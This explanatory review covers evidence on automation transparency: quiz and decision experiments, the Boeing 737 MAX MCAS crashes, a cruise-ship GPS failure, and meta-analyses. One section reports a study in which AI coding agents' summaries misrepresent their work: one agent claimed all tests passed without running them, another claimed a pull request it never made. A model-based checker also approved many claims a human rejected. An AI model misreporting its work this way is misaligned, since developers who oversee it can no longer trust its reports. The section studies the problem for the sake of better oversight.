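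Palod's participants mostly could not check the answers, but some were more able to than others. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. A one-sided argument raised the share of correct judgments from 47% to 61% among those who might have found the solution, but only from 47% to 51% among those who could not. This fits the idea that an argument is most useful to a reader who can follow and test it, although the groups were small. The results for reasoning traces fit less well, since traces raised the share of correct judgments by 12 to 14 percentage points in both groups.

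People with expertise can check an explanation quickly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams that included AI systems. In one phase, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Always picking the better AI answer, which would have required knowing the solution, would have given 78%.

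Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Someone who knows the subject can tell in seconds whether a clue fits an answer. Confidence figures were little use when players and the AI disagreed, and players' decisions based on them were right only 52% of the time.

The study was observational, so the AI systems may have cited clues more often on questions that were easier to settle. Explanations also had little influence overall. Players gave one as their reason in about 4% of the decisions that the researchers coded, compared with 55% for agreement between AI systems and 35% for their own knowledge.

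The quiz also showed that citations can mislead. Quotation marks and wording that resembled the question were among the best predictors of which explanation players would choose, but not of which answer was right. Reliance on evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked high as a predictor of both. A quotation helps an operator verify an answer only if the operator checks it, and a model can produce quotations for a wrong answer just as easily.

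Some advice is hard to check no matter what explanation comes with it. A member of the public cannot confirm that a mole is harmless by looking at a map of the pixels that influenced a classifier. Confirming it takes a biopsy, and until then the best evidence about the prediction is how often the classifier has been right in similar cases.

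## Accidents and records from systems in use

Accident investigators can show that a failure is possible in real conditions, and field researchers can show how people work when nobody has arranged the task for them. Neither can say how often a failure occurs unless someone has also counted the uneventful cases. They also cannot say what the same people would have done with a different display, whereas an experimenter can measure a display's effect by giving similar people different displays.

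### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The new engines did not fit under the low wings, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft, the 737 MAX, handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the nose was already high, the new engines tended to push it higher, and in one test manoeuvre pilots felt the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance.

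Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. When the vanes proved unsatisfactory, the engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail. Pilots move the same surface, usually with thumb switches, to take pressure off the controls. They call this trimming.

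*Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019), Senate testimony by the then chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked. MCAS trimmed the nose down only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps in and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. If the pilot trimmed back and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and trimmed down again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single sensor stuck on a high reading could set it off repeatedly.

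One Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. When another asked about faulty data in June 2016, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Angle-of-attack sensors were known to fail. The committee's staff cite a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. That many reports are enough to make a failure foreseeable, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of flights.

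### How MCAS disappeared from view

A design memo from November 2012 included a warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing dropped this light and instead used the one for an older function, the speed trim system. With a separate light, pilots would have known that MCAS existed. But the light probably would not have come on in the accidents, because MCAS did activate, based on false data.

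Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees noted that emphasising MCAS as "a new function" might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim and to use the name MCAS only internally. An entry in a Boeing database listed cost as a reason, because each new term required changes to manuals and training.

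In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing remove MCAS from the crew manual, saying it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. "Transparent" here means that the crew would not notice the system working. The FAA agreed to the request. The committee's staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

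Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS by name, and as new, to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines. The committee accepts that regulators received information about MCAS, and it found a 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines with two slides on the system. The information did not reach most pilots. Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and avoid teaching them system details.

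Muilenburg's principle is sensible in general, since operators cannot absorb everything about a complex machine. But Boeing's safety case relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The committee's staff found no sign that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

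### Three flights with a faulty sensor

MCAS acted on false readings from the left sensor during three flights. On each, that sensor read much higher than the right one, and the captain's control column began to shake at take-off to warn of a stall. The displays on the two sides also showed different airspeeds and altitudes.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
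|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between sensors | about 20° | about 20° | about 59° |
| What pilots had been told about MCAS | nothing in the manual | nothing in the manual | supposedly informed |
| Response to the nose-down trim | countered it, then switched off electric trim | countered it more than 20 times | countered it in part, switched off electric trim, apparently switched it on again |
| Outcome | landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

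Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after six minutes. Together they killed 346 people. (Skraaning and colleagues give the total as 364, which reverses the last two digits.)

The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight flew the same aircraft as the crew of flight 610, with the same fault. After several rounds of nose-down trim, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

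The crew that flew the aircraft before Lion Air Flight 610 told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings. But the aircraft's log did not mention the constant stall warning or the crew's use of the runaway stabiliser procedure, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, which Molloy (2019) summarises in *Lion Air Flight 610*. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked two facts that would have helped them considerably in understanding the problem.

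Over 80% of the MAX fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft, also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. The alert was supposed to appear whenever the sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but the software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety. The committee's staff think a working alert could have led the earlier crew, and then the mechanics, to the bad sensor before flight 610 left.

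### When the confusion began

Many accounts of the crashes focus on the hidden function. Skraaning and colleagues describe pilots fighting automation that they could neither understand nor control, and believe that transparency could have helped them tremendously. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, a later journal article, calls the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". According to the Los Angeles Times (2019) summary of the Indonesian report, the Lion Air aircraft crashed because nobody had told its pilots how to respond quickly when the automated system malfunctioned.

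In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues, a team led from NASA, argue that the crews were already confused before MCAS activated. On flight 610, the stall warning began as the aircraft was leaving the ground, too late to stop safely on the runway and too low to recover from a real stall. Fear at such a moment makes it harder to reason through a complicated problem. Seconds later, the altitude and airspeed alerts appeared.

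The 737 has separate instruments and computers for the left and right seats. When the two sides disagree, the pilots have to work out which to trust. The Lion Air captain asked for the correct checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they finished it. When the pilots raised the flaps, a normal step after take-off, they unknowingly allowed MCAS to start.

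For several minutes the captain trimmed the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down. He may not have been fully aware of doing this while the control column shook in his hands, and he never mentioned the trimming. After 21 activations, he handed control to the first officer, who did not trim the nose back up enough.

The three flights fit the NASA account better than an account based on MCAS alone. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived without having read about MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew died despite supposedly having heard about it and how to disable it. Knowing that the function existed was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. The comparison cannot show how much difference this knowledge made, because it covers only three flights and the sensor error on the Ethiopian flight was almost three times as large as on the Lion Air flights.

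It also does not justify the decision to hide MCAS. A message that MCAS was trimming the nose down would have given the Lion Air captain something to tell the first officer before handing over control, but it might only have added to the distractions in the cockpit. No one has run an experiment to find out whether such a message would have helped.

Some of the difficulty came from how the controls behaved. In *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues compare the MAX's trim system with its predecessor's. Pulling back on the column stopped any electric nose-down trim on the older aircraft, but on the MAX it stopped only trim from the autopilot or the speed trim system, not from MCAS. Engineers had deliberately disabled the cut-off for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. No instrument showed which system was trimming, so a pilot could not predict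 whether pulling back would stop the trim.

A display that named the active system would have shown pilots which system was acting, but the controls would still have been inconsistent, which Barshi and colleagues class as a problem that visibility cannot solve. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could make only a single input. This removed the danger of repeated inputs adding up, even if the pilots were not monitoring the system.

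The crews most needed to know which sensor was wrong and what to do first. The disagreement alert would have given them part of this information, but they would still have had to decide which sensor to believe. Sumwalt reports that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the stall warning and other alerts that a bad sensor would also cause. Boeing had therefore never measured how pilots would respond to the movement and the alerts together. The safety board recommended diagnostic tools that help pilots see which of many warnings to deal with first.

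The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors, and one of its investigators said the crash would not have happened if any of them had been absent. If so, a better display could have prevented it, but so could a second sensor or a fuller log entry. The accident does not show which of these would prevent the most accidents in future.

### Why stability control can stay hidden

Electronic stability control, the earlier example of seeing-through transparency, is also hidden from drivers. Skraaning and colleagues report that it saves thousands of lives worldwide every year, so hidden automation is not dangerous in itself.

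Stability control helps a car go where the driver is steering, whereas MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. In the accidents, it did so in response to false readings from a broken sensor. Its inputs could also add up over several minutes until the pilots no longer had the strength to overcome them.

The more general difference is that Boeing expected pilots to diagnose an MCAS fault, at least well enough to choose the right procedure within seconds, whereas nobody expects a driver to diagnose a stability control fault during a skid. In a 2014 email, someone at Boeing asked whether the cockpit needed to announce an MCAS failure at all, writing, "after all, what would the crew do?" According to the safety assessment, the crew would recognise the problem and stop it.

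Before hiding a function, a designer can check whether the safety case depends on a person stepping in. If it does, that person needs enough information to know when and how to do so. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe with several sensors that had to agree, better sensor maintenance and a cockpit where other alerts did not obscure the problem. Pilots would have needed to know less about such a design because it would have relied less on them.

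### A silent failure at sea

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as though they were satellite positions. When the ship ran aground more than a day later, it was about 17 miles off course.

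The receiver displayed a small "DR" to show that it had switched to dead reckoning, but the officers did not notice it. The system was therefore transparent if transparency means disclosing its state, but not if it requires that users understand that state. The ship's other radio navigation system was working and would have revealed the error to anyone who properly compared the two positions. But the officers had no reason to suspect a fault, since the ship appeared to be exactly where it should be.

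The MAX crews, by contrast, knew something was wrong, but there were so many warnings that it was hard to tell what. Displaying more information would not have helped either crew much, because the ship's officers needed one clear alarm and the pilots needed their existing alarms sorted for them.

### Radiologists and software developers

Accidents are rare, so they reveal little about ordinary work with an opaque aid. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast and lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

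Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of examining a result by relating it to what they knew and could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools had little influence on their decisions.

A hospital can therefore buy an accurate aid and gain little from it if its doctors have no way to resolve disagreements with it. Some professionals can make up for missing explanations by examining the case themselves, if they have the time and the evidence. But the three departments used different tools for different tasks, so opacity alone cannot explain why they differed. The study also does not show whether the radiologists who engaged with their tool accepted the right results.

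An AI coding agent may read files, edit code and run commands for an hour while the developer does something else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with 17 developers, who mostly supervised agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found plain records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

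### Reports that coding agents write about themselves

When a coding agent finishes, it writes a message about what it did, and many developers read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the agents' logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions from real software projects. The logs contain 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a test. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, records each action automatically.

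Their main measure is omission, the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, meaning that a report included about one action in eleven.

The median omission of 0.95 is less bad than it sounds, because it mainly shows that reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence such as "I updated the tests in twelve files" would count as covering a single action. Four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, which is an omission of 0.93, so the typical report referred to nearly as many actions as its length allowed.

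The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. The researchers had a language model read the report and list the types of action it implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and executing. They then compared its counts with those in the log. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the list leaves actions out or includes extra ones. The average was 0.20.

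A short list also scores low even when it is accurate. Against a log of 59 actions, a list of four correct actions would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the median score of 0.14. The measure ignores which files the agent changed and whether the changes worked, which a developer would usually care about more than the number of files it read. No human readers took part, so the study did not measure how well developers understand what their agents have done.

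Reports left out about as much when the work went well as when it didn't. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer cannot take a sparse report as a sign of trouble.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They measured how much of the report's sequence of action types appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log of what the agent did. A positive difference means the report resembles the plan more than the log. The median difference was exactly zero, but the difference tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

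Part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so the result cannot be above zero. More generally,

drift towards the plan ≤ (share of the plan not carried out in order) × (length of plan / length of report)

The highest possible result rises as the agent departs further from the plan, even if the agent ignores the plan when it writes its report. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, does not remove this limit. Agents may well describe the work they intended instead of the work they did, but a convincing test would need to compare each report with what the arithmetic alone would produce.

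### The check that failed

The researchers had also hoped to measure how many claims were false. They used simple rules to match some claims to the log and a language model to classify the rest. To test the model, they classified 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

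The model and the human agreed on 55 of the 99 claims. They would have agreed on about 45 by chance, given how often each marked a claim "supported". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the model marked the claim "supported" and the human did not.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. The hand-coded figure, 63 of 99, can't replace it, because they chose that sample to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims. The omission figure is safer to use, because a model that accepts too many matches would undercount omissions rather than exaggerate them.

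A developer might reasonably use a second model to verify an agent's report, but in this case a model with access to the log approved more than half of the claims that a human reader rejected.

In one hand-checked example, an agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, a formal proposal to merge code, but the log contained no command that would create one.

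### When a system writes its own account

In almost all the earlier experiments, a designer decided what the display would contain. The Recommender's chart had a fixed place for each weather condition, so a participant could see that the storm symbol was missing. A written report has no such layout, so if an agent leaves out the tests, there is no gap for the reader to see. Park's participants also had trouble noticing missing steps in written reasoning.

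The same model also does the work and writes the report. If it mistakes a search through test files for a test run, it may repeat the error in the report, where it will read as smoothly as a true statement. This is the problem of unfaithful explanations again, but here the reader can check the report against a log of what the agent did, whereas there is no plain record of why a language model chose an answer.

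A developer needs the few facts that would change what to do next, such as a skipped test or a deleted file. Likewise, the Lion Air log entry was harmful because it left out two particular facts. The aim should not be to mention a larger share of the actions, since a report that listed all 59 would be as tedious as the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces show the plan, the log and the report together, and mark planned steps that the agent never carried out. They would also treat claims about outcomes differently from claims about actions. A claim about an action, such as "I edited the settings file", is easy to link to the edit. A claim about an outcome, such as "All tests pass", needs a link to the action that verified it, so that the developer can open the test run and read the result. If there was no test run, the interface could flag the claim.

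## Reviews and meta-analyses

Individual experiments on transparency can support conflicting views of it, so reviewers have tried to judge the evidence as a whole. A narrative review describes the studies and the overall direction of their findings, while a meta-analysis converts their results to a common scale and averages them.

### What a meta-analysis pools

The common scale is usually the standardised difference. For an experiment that compares a fuller display with a sparser one,

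d = (average score with the fuller display − average score with the sparser one) / standard deviation of the scores

A d of 0.5 means the two averages are half a standard deviation apart, whether the scores are trust ratings, seconds or correct decisions. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

A meta-analytic average gives more weight to more precise studies. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, which is realistic when one study's display is a bar chart and another's is a paragraph of text. It estimates the average true effect and τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects.

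A designer needs both numbers. Suppose, for example, that each study has 60 participants in two equal groups, the average effect on performance is 0.3, and τ is 0.6.

| | 10 studies | 81 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range for the average effect | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Likely range for the effect in a new system | −1.2 to 1.8 | −0.9 to 1.5 |

The average effect is clearly above zero with 81 studies but could be zero with ten. On these assumptions, though, a fuller display would worsen performance in about 31% of new systems however many studies are averaged, because adding studies does not make the true effects more alike.

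Research on transparency is especially hard to pool because the high-transparency display in one experiment may show less than the low-transparency display in another. Adding a reason to a recommendation and adding the age of a report to that reason both count as increasing transparency, but they had opposite effects in Wright's first convoy experiment. Experiments may also measure performance differently, as correct decisions, speed or fuel saved. If a display only makes people agree with the aid more often, even a change in the share of correct decisions may only reflect how accurate the aid is.

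### Two pooled results

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens strongly favours transparency. Short gives its effect sizes separately for routine tasks and for recovery when the automation failed.

| Effect of adding transparency | Overall | Routine tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

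If these are standardised differences, the overall effect on errors is large. The average person with the more transparent display would make fewer errors than about 84% of people with the less transparent one.

The benefit of transparency was less than half as large when the automation failed, which is when an operator most needs to understand it. The overall figure is also a poor measure of the benefit during failures. If it is a weighted average of the figures for working and failed automation, failures make up only about 5% of the weight.

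The rise in dependence during failures is harder to interpret. It could mean people followed wrong advice more often, in which case transparency increased misuse even though errors fell. It could also mean people kept using the automation after a fault they understood, which would be sensible. A single pooled figure for dependence cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The overall effect on errors is also about twice as large as the effects in the Western Australian experiments, although their chart made every error that mattered visible. Tatasciore and colleagues planned their sample size around an effect of 0.43 from the group's earlier work, and the hit rate then improved by 0.43 and 0.46 in their two experiments. (These figures come from comparing each person with themselves, so the scale is not exactly the same.)

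The less favourable meta-analysis comes from Rajabiyazdi's 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. The search began with 660 articles on seeing-into transparency and 629 more from reference lists, and 46 experiments qualified. Each had to be a randomised controlled trial in which people faced uncertainty and had something to lose, and had to compare displays with and without particular information about the automation.

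One of the resulting analyses, in Rajabiyazdi's thesis *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies of task performance and gave no basis for concluding that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies. Overall, the thesis found "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human–computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi added that different versions of transparency had led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

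### Why the two disagree

| | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 10, out of 46 eligible |
| What counted as transparency | explanations of how the system works, its confidence ratings, or its raw data | disclosure of information about the automation |
| How studies were matched | not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | by how many types of information the display added |
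| Main outcomes | trust, dependence and errors | task performance |

The difference in the number of studies could explain much of the disagreement. In the invented example above, the same average effect is clear with 81 studies and uncertain with ten. Rajabiyazdi did not find an average benefit, but that is much weaker than evidence that there is none.

The two analyses also define transparency differently. Sargent and colleagues count a confidence rating as transparency, although a rating can improve decisions without revealing any reasoning, as it did for the pilots in the icing simulator. Rajabiyazdi sorted comparisons by whether the fuller display added one, two or more types of information. Adding one item to an already informative screen will probably do less than replacing a bare recommendation with a full account. Sorting this way makes the studies within each group more alike, but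 leaves fewer of them in each.

Thirty of the 46 experiments in Rajabiyazdi's review measured task performance, but some lacked the statistics needed for pooling and others were too different from the rest to combine. If researchers report fewer statistics when they find no effect, the missing results would probably have made transparency look worse. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Adding more studies does not solve either problem, because a collection of 81 can have the same bias as a collection of ten.

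The two results are therefore compatible. Transparency probably reduces errors on average, perhaps by less than the figure of 0.99, but its effects vary too much for a designer to assume that a particular display will help.

### What the narrative reviews add

Bhaskara's 2017 review covered five studies and, according to Rajabiyazdi, so did the 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft. In the 2017 review, seeing an agent's reasons generally improved performance and did not seem to affect response time or workload, but further information sometimes made performance worse. The results for trust conflicted. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, but in Selkowitz's work on a robotic mule, reasons raised trust and uncertainty information did not.

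Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and grouped them by the human's task. When people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, transparency looked promising for performance and situation awareness, with no added mental workload. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored an agent. Results also varied with how fully designers had integrated the extra information into the main display, which may help explain why nuclear crews did not benefit from a procedure agent's separate displays.

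Short concludes from this review that more transparency does not always improve accuracy, and adds that no study reported a statistically reliable decrease. That gives too favourable a picture of the field as a whole. Bhaskara counts two studies in which additional information worsened performance, and in a 2021 experiment Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues found that people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

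Later papers tend to cite the favourable reviews. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites Bhaskara, Sargent and van de Merwe for the claim that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload. The word "can" is accurate, but the summary omits Rajabiyazdi's result.

*Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* (Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, 2025), a newer review of 14 articles, describes a shift from displays that always show a great deal towards displays that adapt to the person and the situation. This is a trend in what researchers recommend and does not establish that adaptive displays work better. Tatasciore and colleagues found that letting people choose how much to see did not improve their decisions.

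### The record of the SAT model

The SAT model is testable because it specifies what each level of transparency should contain and how it should help the operator. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues checked the model's predictions against the experiments published by then.

They distinguished verifying the model, which means showing that a display contains what the model prescribes at each level, from validating it, which means showing that operators then perform as the model predicts. Displays at the same nominal level had different contents, so verification had already failed, and it was unclear what the performance results were testing.

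Those results were also inconsistent. Task performance sometimes improved from level to level and sometimes did not. Effects on workload were mostly weak and not statistically reliable, although one experiment found large ones for some aspects of workload. The evidence on trust was compelling in one experiment but limited to particular blocks of trials in another.

Results on situation awareness, the idea on which the model rests, were sparse. Three of the publications reported no observations of it, and another found no effect. Selkowitz and colleagues confirmed several predictions, but the effects were small. (Skraaning and colleagues print them as 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where that would be enormous, so they presumably mean 0.06 to 0.07.)

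Skraaning and colleagues concluded that this evidence was not enough to validate the model. They also wanted experiments to include a baseline condition, because comparing one transparency level with the next does not show whether either is better than no transparency. The model's developers had called it an effective tool for calibrating trust in 2018. It is still a useful checklist of what to consider displaying, but it does not prove that a display will work.

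### Explanations and human–AI teams

Meta-analyses of AI advice often use a different yardstick. They compare the person and the AI working together with whichever of the two does better alone, and call the difference synergy:

synergy = (performance together − performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

A display can therefore improve decisions even if synergy remains negative. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 85%, and the two together in 78%. An explanation that raises the joint figure to 80% helps, but the hospital would still get more correct diagnoses from the AI alone.

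Short cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as finding that AI explanations improve people's performance. When people given AI advice with explanations are compared with people who have no AI, good advice alone could produce such a gain.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 74 studies in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Neither explanations nor confidence information changed the overall result.

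In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this result reflects how researchers run their experiments. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants were not told the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 studies had any conditions with outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 370 effect sizes to see whether feedback mattered.

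| | Effect sizes | Estimated synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The negative estimate for explanations without feedback is the best-supported result. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. The difference between the two estimates was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. There was no sign that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations.

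No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the effects stayed in the same direction. They still call for experiments that manipulate feedback directly.

Their account is plausible because an explanation can teach people how an aid tends to behave only if they find out when the aid was wrong. One Recommender experiment gave such feedback, and the fuller chart began to help only after the first 50 missions. A study of typical length would have ended too soon to show the benefit. However, Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly when feedback is noisy or delayed, as it often is at work.

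Raees and Papangelis come closest to reviewing appropriate reliance itself, because they included only studies that measured it objectively. They coded seven of their 22 studies as showing a positive influence, five a negative influence and six no clear effect.

These counts are a rough guide. A study of 50 people counts as much as one of 1,000, the categories overlap, and some of the negative influences, such as a difficult task, are circumstances that a designer would not choose as a remedy. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

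Explanations based on examples or on the most important features had no effect, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. Positive influences included a second opinion, explanations in the form of a deduction, and cognitive forcing, which means designing the interface so that people have to think before accepting advice. These results fit the earlier finding that an explanation helps most when it gives people a way to check the answer. But asking for more thought is not always enough, since a prompt to check carefully did not help users of the Recommender.

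### Higher trust and more appropriate trust

Many meta-analyses measure how much people trust automation. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), for example, used 164 comparisons from 30 studies. Average trust cannot show whether people's trust became more appropriate, because raising trust makes it more appropriate only for people who trusted the aid too little.

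Suppose one decision aid is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but people rate their trust in each at 75 out of 100. Suppose also that the ideal rating equals the aid's accuracy. One new display looks impressive and raises both ratings by 10 points. Another shows people how accurate each aid is.

| | Trust in the 90% aid | Trust in the 60% aid | Average change in trust | Average gap between trust and accuracy |
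|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 75 | | 15 |
| Impressive display | 85 | 85 | +10 | 15 |
| Informative display | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A meta-analysis of trust ratings would show a benefit from the impressive display but not from the informative one, even though only the informative display made trust more appropriate.

Trust also predicts people's behavior imperfectly. Sargent's figures for transparency are 0.81 for trust and 0.45 for dependence, close to the two-to-one ratio that Patton and Wickens found for accuracy in their 2024 meta-analysis. Workload may be part of the reason, since Short cites evidence from Ku and colleagues that trust predicts dependence less well when people are busy. Dependence alone is also an imperfect measure of appropriate trust.

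Tatasciore and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by pooling six of their group's own experiments, including those with disappointing results. All six used nearly the same task and display, and the analysis kept good and bad advice separate. With the fuller display, people reported higher trust and usability and lower workload, and they decided faster. They also responded better to good advice, but not to bad advice. Some of the extra trust was probably appropriate, because people had been rejecting too much good advice. But readers could not have told from a pooled trust score alone whether people had also begun to accept more of the aid's mistakes.
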